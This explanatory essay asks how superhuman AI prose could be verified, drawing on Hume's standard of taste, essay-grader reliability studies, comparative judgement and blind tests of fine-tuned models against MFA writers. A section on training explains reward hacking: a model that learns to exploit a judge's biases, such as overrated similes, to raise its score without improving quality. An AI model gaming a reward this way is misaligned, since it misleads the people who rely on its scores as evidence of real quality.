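# Can writing be judged superhuman? Testing prose quality beyond what human and model raters can tell

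## What superhuman writing would mean and what could count as a check

Superhuman writing is writing that is better than the best human writers can produce. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce stories, essays, explanations and appeals, and some of their makers and readers think the results are very good. But even if a model did write better than any human, people might not be able to confirm it. People normally judge writing by asking readers, who disagree, have biases and miss things. Examiners have long faced this problem when marking essays, as have philosophers when asking whether taste has a standard. AI companies had to deal with it in practice once they began to train models to write well.

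On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced on X that his company had trained a model that was good at creative writing. He posted a short story it had written in response to a prompt asking for metafiction, which is fiction that draws attention to its own making, about AI and grief. In the story a program imitates a dead man, Kai, for Mila, who misses him, and breaks off to admit that neither Mila nor Kai exists. Altman wrote that this was the first time AI writing had really struck him. The Guardian published the story the next day as "A Machine-Shaped Hand".

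The novelists Jeanette Winterson and Kamila Shamsie both enjoyed the story, and Winterson called it beautiful and moving, according to The Express Tribune's *Will AI conquer literature?* (2025). The literary scholar Rachele Dini (2025), in *Literature Is Not a Vibe*, found it evasive and full of mixed metaphors. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *They Took MY Job?*, collected reactions from X, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called the story "obvious slop". Patrick McKenzie, an admirer also quoted by Mowshowitz, thought that giants of the genre would envy the line "They don't tell you what they take." But Dini cites the next sentence, in which the narrator recalls that selenium tastes of rubber bands, as one of her examples of nonsense.

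Dini also gave the same prompt to ChatGPT-4o ten times. She repeatedly got stories about a program that stands in for somebody's dead partner or child, and eight of the ten had a language model as narrator. Altman was showing off a different, unreleased model, so her result is only loosely relevant to his. But readers can't detect this kind of repetition from a single story, so a claim about a writer has to rest on more than one text.

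Andy Liu's essay *when llms can write fiction, how will we know?*, published the month after the announcement, treated the dispute as a sign of a general difficulty. Liu doubted that all readers share a rubric on which a model could be trained, because people want different and often conflicting things from fiction. He had trouble judging the sample himself, since he had read little metafiction and mostly disliked it, and he saw no reason to expect better of the average voter. Specialists, he argued, have a stake in the result, because people who build language models want them to succeed and many writers would rather not be automated. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* supports his point about writers, reporting that 97% of the novelists in its survey were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels.

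Hiding the author's identity deals with part of this. LiFO's *Έρευνα*, a Greek magazine's report, describes a psychological study in which 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. ChatGPT's stories got higher ratings for interest and quality. Yet readers rated a story more highly when they believed a human had written it, and those who liked AI gave higher ratings to stories labelled as ChatGPT's. Readers' opinions of AI can therefore raise or lower their ratings of the prose. In two further experiments, 905 adults tried to say which of two stories an AI had written. About 40% got it right in one experiment and 52% in the other, which suggests that blinding works on ordinary readers of short fiction. It may work less well on people who know the models' habits, since participants with more experience of AI systems did slightly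 better.

Liu hoped to ask narrower questions. Experts would score separate aspects of a story, models might learn to do the same, and readers could look for writing that scored well on the aspects they cared about. This would probably make scores easier to interpret. But it's not clear that this would help us judge writing that is better than anything we have, since a rubric based on existing fiction wouldn't include qualities that nobody has named yet.

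### Three senses of "superhuman"

When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, spectators who could not have followed either side's plans could still check the result. Similarly, a simple program can confirm that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, even if no living mathematician could have found the proof. A procedure like this, which determines whether a piece of work succeeded without relying on anyone's opinion of it, is called a *verifier*. Verifiers are so useful because they can be much weaker than the thing they check. A reader who judges prose on its merits doesn't have this advantage, because readers can only give credit for merits they perceive.

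How much this matters depends on what the claim of superhuman writing is.

AI writing is superhuman in the *comparative* sense if competent readers who don't know who wrote what prefer it to the best human writing of its kind. For example, experienced editors might read twenty stories by a model mixed with twenty by the finest living short-story writers, with the names removed, and mostly choose the model's. The human stories must really be the best, and there must be enough stories that one lucky success can't decide the result. The ratings that LiFO reports don't come close to meeting this standard, because beating three particular human stories falls short of beating the best, such as Chekhov's. One of the story's defenders in Mowshowitz's collection complained that critics kept comparing it to Borges and David Foster Wallace. He was right that nobody had claimed it was that good, but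 a claim of superhuman writing does require comparison with writers like Borges.

In the *hidden* sense, superhuman writing is better in ways unaided readers cannot perceive. Suppose a model writes a long novel in which hundreds of small correspondences between scenes, more than anyone can hold in memory, change what each scene means. Editors might rate it the same as a well-made ordinary novel, and more ratings of the same kind would never reveal the difference. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as from readers who find the book better after someone shows them the pattern. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a clever enough commentary can make a reader admire almost anything.

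In the *outcome* sense, a text is superhuman if it affects its readers more than any text a human could write. A medicine leaflet would qualify if it led more patients to take the right dose than the best possible human leaflet would. An experimenter can compare leaflets by assigning them to readers at random and counting how many take the right dose. Nobody has to understand why one leaflet works better, so this is the closest that writing comes to chess. But the experimenter can only test against the best human leaflets available, and the count covers one effect on one group of readers. A *reader outcome* is a measured effect of this sort, such as questions answered, links clicked or money given.

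### The vocabulary of judging

A *rater* is any person or model that scores a text or chooses between texts. Yudkowsky answered a challenge by writing his own story to Altman's prompt, and an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said he found the model's story more compelling. Roon ran the creative-writing project and conceded that he was not objective. His choice was a *pairwise comparison*, a judgment of which of two texts is better. The *win rate* of a writer or system is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The *preference margin*, written δ, is the win rate minus one half. A system that wins 55 comparisons in 100 has a win rate of 0.55 and a δ of 0.05. A δ of zero means raters are evenly split.

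*Agreement* is how often raters concur beyond chance. Two people who choose by tossing coins will concur about half the time, so the usual statistic, κ, subtracts the luck:

κ = (observed concurrence − chance concurrence) / (1 − chance concurrence)

If two raters agree on 70 of 100 pairs and would agree on 50 by chance, κ is 0.20 / 0.50, or 0.4. κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and agreement between essay readers is often well below 1.

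*Reliability* is how far a second set of similar raters would give the same result. *Validity* is whether a score measures the quality people think it measures. A program that graded novels by word count would be perfectly reliable but useless for judging quality. Human raters' scores can also be reliable but invalid if the raters share a *style bias*, a tendency to reward length, polish, formatting or ornament regardless of content. Adding more raters with the same bias makes the result more reliable but doesn't reduce the bias.

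A test is *saturated* when it no longer separates the systems it compares, because scores have hit the maximum or because raters cannot tell the outputs apart. A δ of zero is therefore hard to interpret. If editors split evenly between a model and a great novelist, the two may be equally good, or one may be better by a margin that the editors can't see.

A *model judge* is a language model used to rate writing. In Mowshowitz's collection, one such judge, Anthropic's then-current Claude 3.7, called the OpenAI story "brilliant". There are reasons not to rely on that verdict. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) show a model choosing its own paragraph over one by Annie Ernaux, who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, and praising its own for clarity and emotional depth. They also tested leading models of the time against human judgments, mostly from experts, of which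 text was better written, and the models did little better than chance.

### Why training depends on the judge

The quality of the judge matters beyond ranking writers, because the same judgments shape the models. In the kind of training that produced the recent gains in mathematics and programming, a model attempts a problem many times, a scorer grades the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics and code, the scorer can be a verifier that checks the final answer or runs the program. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that writing has no equivalent. Developers can instead score writing with a *reward model*, a model that has learned to predict human judgments.

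A text's score is *q* + *e*, where *q* is its actual quality and *e* is the judge's error. Training raises the sum without distinguishing between the two. If an extra simile earns a point from a judge who overrates similes, and a better thought earns the same point but is harder to produce, the model will learn to add similes. This is usually called reward hacking, and Chakrabarty and colleagues warn of it when feedback on writing comes from uncalibrated people or models. A judge's bias therefore affects how the model learns to write, whereas in a literary competition it only affects who wins.

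Training a model on raters' approval also makes blind comparisons weaker evidence of quality. The model may win them through *e* rather than *q*, and we can't tell which from the win rate alone. A convincing comparative test would need judges who don't share the errors of the raters used in training. Altman didn't explain in his post how OpenAI had trained its model, so attributing the story's manner to this kind of training would be a guess. But the critic Michelle Santiago Cortes wrote in ArtReview that the most real thing about the story was "how desperate it is to be liked", and a model trained on approval could well end up sounding like that.

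### Hume's standard of taste

The best-known attempt to say what would make one judgment of writing more correct than another is *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume began with two beliefs that seem to conflict. One is that beauty exists in the mind of the person who feels it, so no one's feeling can be false. The other is that anyone who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, as Milton's equal would strike us as ridiculous.

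Hume's solution starts from the observation that Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years later. Fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but not across so many centuries and countries. Hume concluded that some qualities are naturally suited to please human minds, and that people who don't respond to them usually have some defect in their judgment. He took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of the critics with the fewest such defects, who have good sense, delicacy, practice, experience in comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.

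Hume used "delicacy" to mean the ability to detect small ingredients in a mixture. He illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a cask of wine. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key proves the tasters right, but it doesn't improve anyone else's palate. Hume added that their taste would have been just as good if nobody had emptied the cask, only harder to prove. Someone who claims that a text is better in ways others can't detect is in that position, with no key to show. Hume offered general principles of art, drawn from admired works, in place of the key. A bad critic who accepts a principle in other cases has to admit that he overlooked it in this one.

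The proposal is hard to apply to new writing because lasting admiration takes decades at least. Quicker polling would not fix this. On Hume's account, a single quick vote is about the worst test, because a first reading produces a "flutter or hurry of thought" that confuses judgment, and florid, superficial beauty pleases at first but soon palls.

The other standard objection is that the account is circular. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, quotes the philosopher Peter Kivy's version, in which good art is what good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and the critics with the five qualities are those who approve good art. Some of the qualities avoid the circle, since one can check a person's good sense, for example, without mentioning art. Delicacy is harder to check independently, and Hume himself asked where to find such critics and how to tell them from pretenders.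 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* notes that many recent commentators see a regress here instead of a circle, since deciding whether a critic is delicate enough takes another judgment of the same sort.

Windsor replies that good works can be identified by the test of time, without consulting critics, and that principles drawn from those works then show whose taste is delicate. This seems to break the circle, but it relies on the slow part of Hume's theory. A practical way to judge a model released last month would be to choose critics by how well they judge old works whose standing is secure, then show them the model's work. This is a sensible way to pick a panel, but it isn't enough to support a superhuman claim, because a critic who can tell Milton from Ogilby may not be able to tell Milton from something better.

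Even excellent critics sometimes disagree. Hume accepted that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, such as when a reader loves Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. An even split in a panel may therefore reflect the critics' temperaments and be no evidence of which text is better.

Hume's theory also limits how far quality can be hidden. If beauty consists in what suitable readers feel, a merit that no reader could ever come to feel is not a merit. A text can still have merits that people miss at first, and Hume says that many readers can relish a fine stroke once someone points it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some interpreters take his true critics to be ideal judges, not actual people. On that reading, a text could be better than any living reader can tell, and we could not consult the judges who would recognize its quality.

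## Essay graders: how far readers disagree and what averaging repairs

The usual remedy for disagreement among critics is to average their opinions. Examiners have studied how well this works much longer than AI developers have, because a student's grade shouldn't depend on who marks the essay.

The best-known study came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, Diederich, French and Carlton (1961) had 53 distinguished readers grade 300 papers by college freshmen of widely varying ability, using a nine-grade scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers wanted to see how educated people differ when nobody tries to make them agree.

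The readers differed a great deal. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% of the papers got seven, eight or all nine. If a paper gets seven different grades out of nine, its kindest and harshest readers are at least six grades apart. With 53 readers, though, a few eccentrics can produce a spread like that, so the correlation between readers is more informative. Two readers whose grades rise and fall together across the papers have a correlation near 1, and two whose grades are unrelated have a correlation near 0. The median correlation was 0.31. (This isn't the same as κ. A reader who always grades two points lower than a colleague never concurs with her but correlates with her perfectly.)

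Diederich and colleagues attributed more than half of the variation in grades to chance or to the preferences of individual readers. The rest, they found, reflected substantial agreement about which papers were good. Readers in each of the other fields, such as law, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with readers in their own field. The English teachers may have been closer to the common view, or they may have graded more consistently, which would raise their correlation with everybody.

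The researchers then looked for groups of readers with similar standards, using factor analysis, a method for finding clusters in a table of correlations. Readers whose grades correlate more closely with one another's than with everyone else's probably care about the same things. The analysis produced five such "schools of thought". Broad (2003), in *To Tell the Truth*, lists the five factors as ideas, form (organisation and analysis), flavor (style, interest and sincerity), mechanics (errors of grammar and punctuation) and wording. In an earlier ETS study, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) found considerable general agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, plus three weak groupings that they thought might be due to chance. The 1961 study had far more data, which made it easier to distinguish real groups from chance ones.

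### The Spearman-Brown formula

A correlation of 0.31 sounds hopeless, but averaging can do a lot with it. Suppose each grade is the sum of a part that all readers share and a part peculiar to the one reader, and scale the grades so that their total variance is 1. The correlation between two readers, *r*, is then the variance of the shared part, and the peculiar part has variance 1 − *r*. Averaging *k* readers leaves the shared part alone. The peculiar parts partly cancel, so their variance shrinks to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average, *R*, is the shared part's fraction of what remains:

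R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. With *r* = 0.31 and 20 readers, it gives 6.2 / 6.89, or 0.90.

| Readers averaged | Reliability of the average |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 53 | 0.96 |
| 220 | 0.99 |

If two separate panels of 20 such readers graded the same papers, their average grades should correlate at about 0.90, even though any two of the readers would agree rather poorly. This is a good reason not to dismiss opinion-based tests of writing merely because individual readers disagree.

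The 0.31 came from papers of very mixed quality, however, and readers agree more easily about those. If the standard deviation of the papers' merit were half as large and the readers' peculiarities stayed the same, the shared variance would fall to a quarter and *r* to about 0.10. A reliability of 0.90 would then take about 80 readers. Testing a claim of superhuman writing is harder than grading essays in this respect, because the texts being compared are all supposed to be excellent.

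### Comparative judgement

Some of the disagreement between graders comes from how they use the scale. One reader's 6 is another's 8. Examiners can avoid this by asking only which of two essays is better, then fitting the answers to a single scale. They call the method comparative judgement. Each essay gets a position on the scale, and if essays A and B have positions *a* and *b*, the chance that a judge prefers A is

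P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, two essays at the same position on the scale each win half of their comparisons with each other. An essay one unit above another wins 73% of the time, and an essay two units above wins 88%. A computer finds the positions that make the judges' choices most probable. Judges don't have to compare every pair, because comparing A with B and B with C also gives information about how A compares with C.

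Supporters of adaptive comparative judgement have reported very high reliabilities. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 physical geography essays with a reliability of 0.97. By the Spearman-Brown formula, matching that would take the averaged scores of about 72 readers like those in the 1961 study.

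Such numbers are usually scale separation reliabilities. This statistic is the share of the variance in the essays' estimated positions that the model does not attribute to estimation error. If the positions have a variance of 2.0 and the average squared error is 0.4, the reliability is (2.0 − 0.4) / 2.0, or 0.80. The calculation relies on the model having estimated that error correctly.

Whitehouse and Pollitt used an *adaptive* version of the method, in which software pairs essays that seem close in quality to avoid wasting judgments on obvious cases. This inflates the reliability statistic. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, by Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from random data. In rough terms, if judges decided by coin toss, an essay that won its first few comparisons would move up the scale,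 and the software would start pairing it with other lucky essays. It would win about half of those comparisons, as a strong essay would against strong rivals, so it would stay near the top. It would rarely meet the unlucky essays at the bottom, so few comparisons would expose the mistake.

The same thing happens with real judges, though less dramatically. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, ran an adaptive and a non-adaptive study of English essays. The adaptive study reported a reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every essay in a subset with every other, the reliability was 0.82. The non-adaptive study reported 0.70, but its scale matched the principal examiner's marks slightly better than the adaptive scale did, so the higher reliability came with no gain in validity. A later paper by supporters of the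 adaptive method, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the method as a success overall but accepts that Bramley identified a problem with the adaptive pairing.

Comparative judgement is still credible, since 0.82 is a respectable figure and researchers can pair essays at random. Researchers disagree about how many comparisons each essay then needs. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) uses simulations to find when the estimated spread of the essays stabilises, and recommends 41 comparisons per essay. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined 101 existing datasets and concluded that ten per item are generally enough. They think the usual statistic is a fair guide to agreement between raters if researchers require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.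 They also discuss a more direct check, which is to split the data in half, fit a scale to each half, and see whether the scales match. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, are more sceptical because the method is spreading to high-stakes tests with relatively little research behind it.

### Error and taste

Adaptive pairing can inflate the statistic, and according to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, raters working from different standards may inflate it too. The second problem is harder because better software can't fix it, and the ETS readers apparently did have different standards.

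Readers can disagree because they make errors or because their tastes differ. A tired reader who misses the point of a paragraph makes an error, and might grade the essay differently on another day. A reader who always prefers plain prose to ornate prose has a stable taste, so she would give the same grade next week and could defend it. Averaging cancels the errors, which moves the average closer to what the readers would say on careful reflection. But it combines the tastes into a compromise that depends on how many readers of each kind happen to be on the panel.

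Suppose 60% of readers care most about ideas and 40% care most about flavor. Essay A has a strong argument in flat prose, while Essay B is lively but has little substance. If everyone reads carefully, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a second large panel from the same population will give the same result. In a population with the proportions reversed, B wins 60% of comparisons just as reliably, even though neither essay has changed. The win rate therefore depends on the readers at least as much as on the essays.

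Averages can also hide the writing that some readers love most. Suppose half the panel gives one story a 9 and the other half gives it a 3, while everyone gives a second story a 7. The second story has the higher average, 7 to 6. In pairwise comparisons the two stories tie, since half the panel prefers each. Neither result shows that half the readers thought the first story was superb, which a writer or publisher would presumably want to know.

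Broad thinks ETS made this mistake in 1961. He quotes the original report as saying that "competent readers with their diversity of background will genuinely differ in tastes and standards." He argues that the researchers discovered this, then called the disagreement disturbing and set about reducing it. Their five factors became the model for the rubrics that large-scale writing tests have used since, and graders who follow a rubric do agree much more. But Broad objects that rubrics get this agreement by leaving things out. A guide from the California State University lists five marks of a superior essay, such as depth of thought and clear organisation, and he points out that such guides don't mention interest or tone. A grader who finds an essay dull has nowhere on the rubric to record it.

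Haswell (2014), once a critic of Diederich, partly defends him in *Paul B. Diederich?*. He concluded from Diederich's unpublished papers that Diederich meant his grading scale, which grew out of the 1961 factors, to give teachers a common vocabulary for discussing their differences. In Haswell's view, other people turned it into a tool for scoring essays. Even if he is right about the history, Broad's point about rubrics still applies to the tests people built.

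In principle, researchers could separate error from taste by giving readers the same texts again some months later. Verdicts that change at random are mostly error, and those that persist are mostly taste. Researchers could also have each reader judge many texts and look for consistent patterns, as the ETS researchers did. Both methods need more than one vote per reader on one pair of texts.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gathered about 26,000 real chatbot requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It also collected 31,250 human judgments on a sample of language models' answers. Twenty-five people rated each item, enough to show how much readers can disagree about a single answer. Some people scored one answer, and others chose between two answers to the same request.

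Jiang and colleagues measured disagreement with Shannon entropy, which is zero when everyone picks the same option and highest when people spread evenly over the options. With two options, a 25–0 vote has an entropy of 0, a 20–5 vote 0.72, and a 13–12 vote almost 1. They found that entropy was high on average but varied widely, with people largely agreeing about some pairs and badly split over others. Developers often keep only the majority's choice as a training label, which doesn't show whether people mostly agreed or were split.

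Even the full 13–12 count doesn't show whether people were practically tossing coins or belonged to two groups with firm and opposite tastes.

### Reliable scores that measure the wrong thing

In the Spearman-Brown calculation, the shared part of the readers' grades can include a bias they have in common. Suppose that of the 0.31 of shared variance, 0.20 comes from the essays' merit and 0.11 from a shared preference for long essays, and that length is unrelated to merit. The average of twenty readers' grades still has a reliability of 0.90, but it correlates with merit at only 0.76. Even with an infinite number of readers, the correlation would be only 0.80.

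If training removed these readers' shared preference for longer essays and changed nothing else, the reliability of 20 readers would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, because that preference had made their scores more alike. Their correlation with merit would rise from 0.76 to 0.92. The split between merit and bias here is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on these numbers. Someone who chose between the two panels by reliability would choose the worse one. In practice, nobody could calculate the correlation with merit, because no separate measurement of merit exists. Vitello and Bramley had to check their scales against an examiner's marks, which are another expert opinion.

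Thompson, in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, accepts that English teachers can agree when they quickly sort papers by general impression, but he says researchers still don't know which qualities decide the sorting. Without knowing that, we can't tell how much of the agreement is about qualities that matter.

Expert agreement can't define writing quality in a test of whether a model writes better than its judges can recognise. If it did, the experts couldn't have missed anything, and the claim would be false by definition. RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI*, from a company that sells comparative-judgement software, claims that a community of experts using the method "effectively manufactures its own ground truth". This may be acceptable for school assessment, since an exam board has to apply some standard and could reasonably adopt the one its teachers hold.

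If the claim does make sense, comparative judgement has one advantage over grades for testing it. A nine-grade scale stops at 9, while a scale fitted to comparisons has no maximum, so a new text can score above the old winners, but only if judges notice that it's better and regularly choose it over them.

Ratings of single texts also miss repetition across texts, which Dini found in ChatGPT-4o's stories. Different models can repeat one another too. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and the 1,250 answers fell into two visible clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. If twenty readers saw only one of the river metaphors, their average rating could be high and perfectly reliable without revealing the repetition.

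## Blind readings of AI fiction against trained writers

A model said to write better than any human has to outperform stronger writers than college freshmen. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI models with young writers from leading US creative writing programmes, without telling readers who had written what.

The researchers wanted to know whether readers would accept a machine's imitation of an author as a substitute, because American courts consider harm to the market for copyrighted books when they decide whether a company may train a model on them. They didn't claim that the models wrote better than everybody, but their experiment resembles the test needed to show that a model is superhuman in the comparative sense.

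### The imitation task

The 28 human writers were aged 25 to 35. All but one had a Master of Fine Arts, the usual advanced qualification in creative writing, or were studying for one. Some have since won fellowships or signed contracts with major publishers. The researchers chose 50 celebrated authors, including Alice Munro, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, and asked for excerpts of up to 450 words in each author's style.

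For each excerpt, the writer received 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage whose content the new excerpt had to cover. The summary for the novelist Ottessa Moshfegh described a narrator who records the television coverage of the September 11 attacks and keeps replaying the footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. The narrator finds the woman beautiful and brave. Writers picked the authors they wanted to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per excerpt. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 human excerpts.

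The models did the same task in two ways. Under *prompting*, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the writers' instructions. The other method was *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on a narrower body of text. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages that the human writers were imitating from this training. They also checked the results for copied phrases and had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward wording. The median cost was $81 per author.

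Readers then saw pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better written. The readers were the 28 MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Three MFA readers and about 20 Prolific readers judged each pair. In a separate set of comparisons, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Altogether, the readers made 10,920 judgments, half of them about quality.

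### From odds ratios to win rates

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the AI excerpt wins with probability *p*, its odds of winning are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − *p*)/*p*. The odds ratio divides the AI's odds by the human's:

OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

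An odds ratio of 1 means that readers are evenly split, and a ratio below 1 means that they prefer the human writers. The ratio is the square of the AI's odds of winning, so it makes preferences look stronger than they are. An odds ratio of 1.87 corresponds to an AI win rate of 0.58, but would be 0.65 if 1.87 were read as the odds of winning. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe an odds ratio of 0.13 as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing, but MFA readers in that condition chose the human excerpt 73% of the time, which is less than three to one.

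| Condition | Readers | Quality judgments | Odds ratio | AI win rate | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | MFA | 450 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Prompting | General | 2,850 | 1.82 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning | MFA | 270 | 1.87 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning | General | 1,890 | 5.42 | 0.70 | 0.12 |

Fine-tuning had an even larger effect on style. MFA readers found the fine-tuned excerpt closer to the original author in 74% of comparisons, and general readers in 80%.

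The three MFA readers probably had real preferences, even though the AI's win rate of 0.58 is close to even. Their κ of 0.67 implies that all three chose the same excerpt in about three-quarters of the pairs, compared with about one quarter if they had tossed coins. They mostly agreed on which pairs the AI had won and which the human had won, and the AI won somewhat more of them. Any two general readers agreed only slightly more often than chance, although averaging the judgments of 20 or so makes up for much of that disagreement.

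Only 270 of the 10,920 judgments bear directly on whether trained readers think the fine-tuned prose is better written. The readers preferred the AI's prose in about 156 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's win rate is 0.52 to 0.64, so the preference margin δ is probably positive but could be as small as 0.02.

Even that interval may be too narrow. It accounts for variation among readers but not among excerpts. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, and a different set of 30 might have fared differently. The researchers had planned to use a statistical model that allowed for differences between prompts as well as readers, but dropped it because the calculations often failed. They say that the two approaches gave similar estimates when both worked. They also found that the AI won most quality comparisons for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few lucky excerpts can't explain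 the whole result. But general readers made 63 of the 72 quality judgments for each author, so that result mostly reflects their judgments.

### When the two groups of readers disagree

When the models were prompted, general readers chose the AI excerpt 57% of the time and MFA readers chose it 27% of the time. Neither result is plausibly due to chance. The two groups also ranked the models differently. GPT-4o did best with general readers, who preferred it to the human writers in 62% of comparisons, but it tied with Gemini for last among MFA readers, who preferred it in 19%. Claude did best with MFA readers, at 43%, which is close enough to half that the human writers' lead over it could be due to chance. A company that tested GPT-4o only on general readers could have claimed in good faith that its model already wrote better than trained writers.

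*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examines the reasons readers gave for their choices. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for his very long sentences: "Why are the sentences so unbearably long in Excerpt1?" MFA readers wrote longer explanations and quoted more of the text. They discussed point of view, imagery, and whether the prose explained too much. They often picked out the same line independently, as when two rejected an imitation of Annie Ernaux for spelling out what its characters' behaviour already showed.

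The MFA readers' high agreement is some reason to trust them more, because people who independently notice the same fault have probably found something in the text. But their agreement could also partly reflect a taste they learned in their training. In interviews after the experiment, one of the writers said that MFA programmes push people to write in a very specific way and that students arrive having read the same books. Another compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of the programmes.

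The question may also have biased the result. The instructions told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and explained fluency as "natural and smooth writing", so a general reader who chose the smoother excerpt was following them. MFA readers seem to have applied their own standards at least some of the time. After learning that they had preferred AI excerpts, one writer admitted looking mainly for readability, and another said that first reactions take over when one reads a short piece out of context. Hume had the same worry about first readings. But people who have just had an unpleasant surprise may be looking for excuses, so these accounts aren't strong evidence.

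If the MFA readers were right about the prompted excerpts, then a large, careful, blind test produced the wrong result because its readers missed faults that better readers could see. The hidden sense of superhuman raises the same problem on a larger scale, because the MFA readers could likewise fail to recognize writing better than any they know.

After fine-tuning, both MFA readers and general readers preferred the AI excerpts. Chakrabarty and Dhillon, using 131 general readers, found no significant difference between the two groups' preferences. With 516 general readers, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that a gap remained, 70% against 58%. The MFA readers' change of mind has at least two explanations. Fine-tuning may have removed the faults they disliked in the prompted excerpts, or it may have removed only the obvious ones. The researchers found far fewer clichés in the fine-tuned excerpts,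 which supports the first explanation, but clichés are among the easiest faults to count, so faults that are harder to spot may remain.

### From MFA writers to the best writers

Suppose the fine-tuned models really did write better excerpts than the MFA writers. Several steps would still separate this from superhuman writing.

The biggest limitation is that readers never had to choose between the AI's imitation of Moshfegh and Moshfegh's own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that readers could have found the original passage online, or might have read it before and favoured it for that reason. This is a sensible precaution, but researchers could avoid the problem by using unpublished passages by the imitated writers. The experiment shows that a model can imitate a great author better than a promising young writer can, but the great author may be far better than both.

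Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that their choice of opponents makes the test conservative, because if AI can compete with the best emerging talent, it probably threatens average writers even more. That is reasonable for a study of the book market, but a claim that AI is superhuman requires the opposite inference, from the writers in the study to better ones. They also point out that many prizewinning novelists have MFAs, but most people with MFAs don't win major prizes, so this is weak evidence of how well a typical graduate writes. The writers in the study also may not have been at their best. There was no deadline, but one of them said in an interview that the task was partly paid labour and that the time available for it was limited.

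The excerpts were also short. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that a short excerpt isolates the voice and style a writer has to sustain in a longer work, and that people write novels piece by piece. They concede that models at the time couldn't write long narratives with a consistent plot and theme, but expect this to change. These are good reasons to test excerpts, but they don't establish that someone who wins on excerpts would win on novels, where much of the achievement lies in how the pieces fit together. Each fine-tuned model also supplied only one excerpt, so readers had no chance to notice repetition.

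Testing whole books would take far more reading. The 270 crucial judgments meant reading at most about 243,000 words, counting both excerpts each time. The same number of judgments between pairs of 100,000-word novels would mean reading 54 million.

Another limitation is that the experiment tested how well people and models could express ideas that a first-rate author had already had. The most striking thing in the Moshfegh excerpts, the narrator's admiration for the falling woman, came from Moshfegh by way of the summary. Chakrabarty and colleagues rightly argue that the task went beyond pastiche, since writers still had to choose their words, syntax and narrative framing. But it did not test the separate skills of coming up with such an idea or developing a new style.

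Finally, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Their poor results with MFA readers under prompting therefore don't show that current models would do as badly. Newer evidence is less detailed. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind quiz that The New York Times ran in March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and AI, and 54% preferred the AI's. The sample is too large for chance to explain the preference, but the readers chose to take the quiz, and the result also depends on which passages the newspaper selected.

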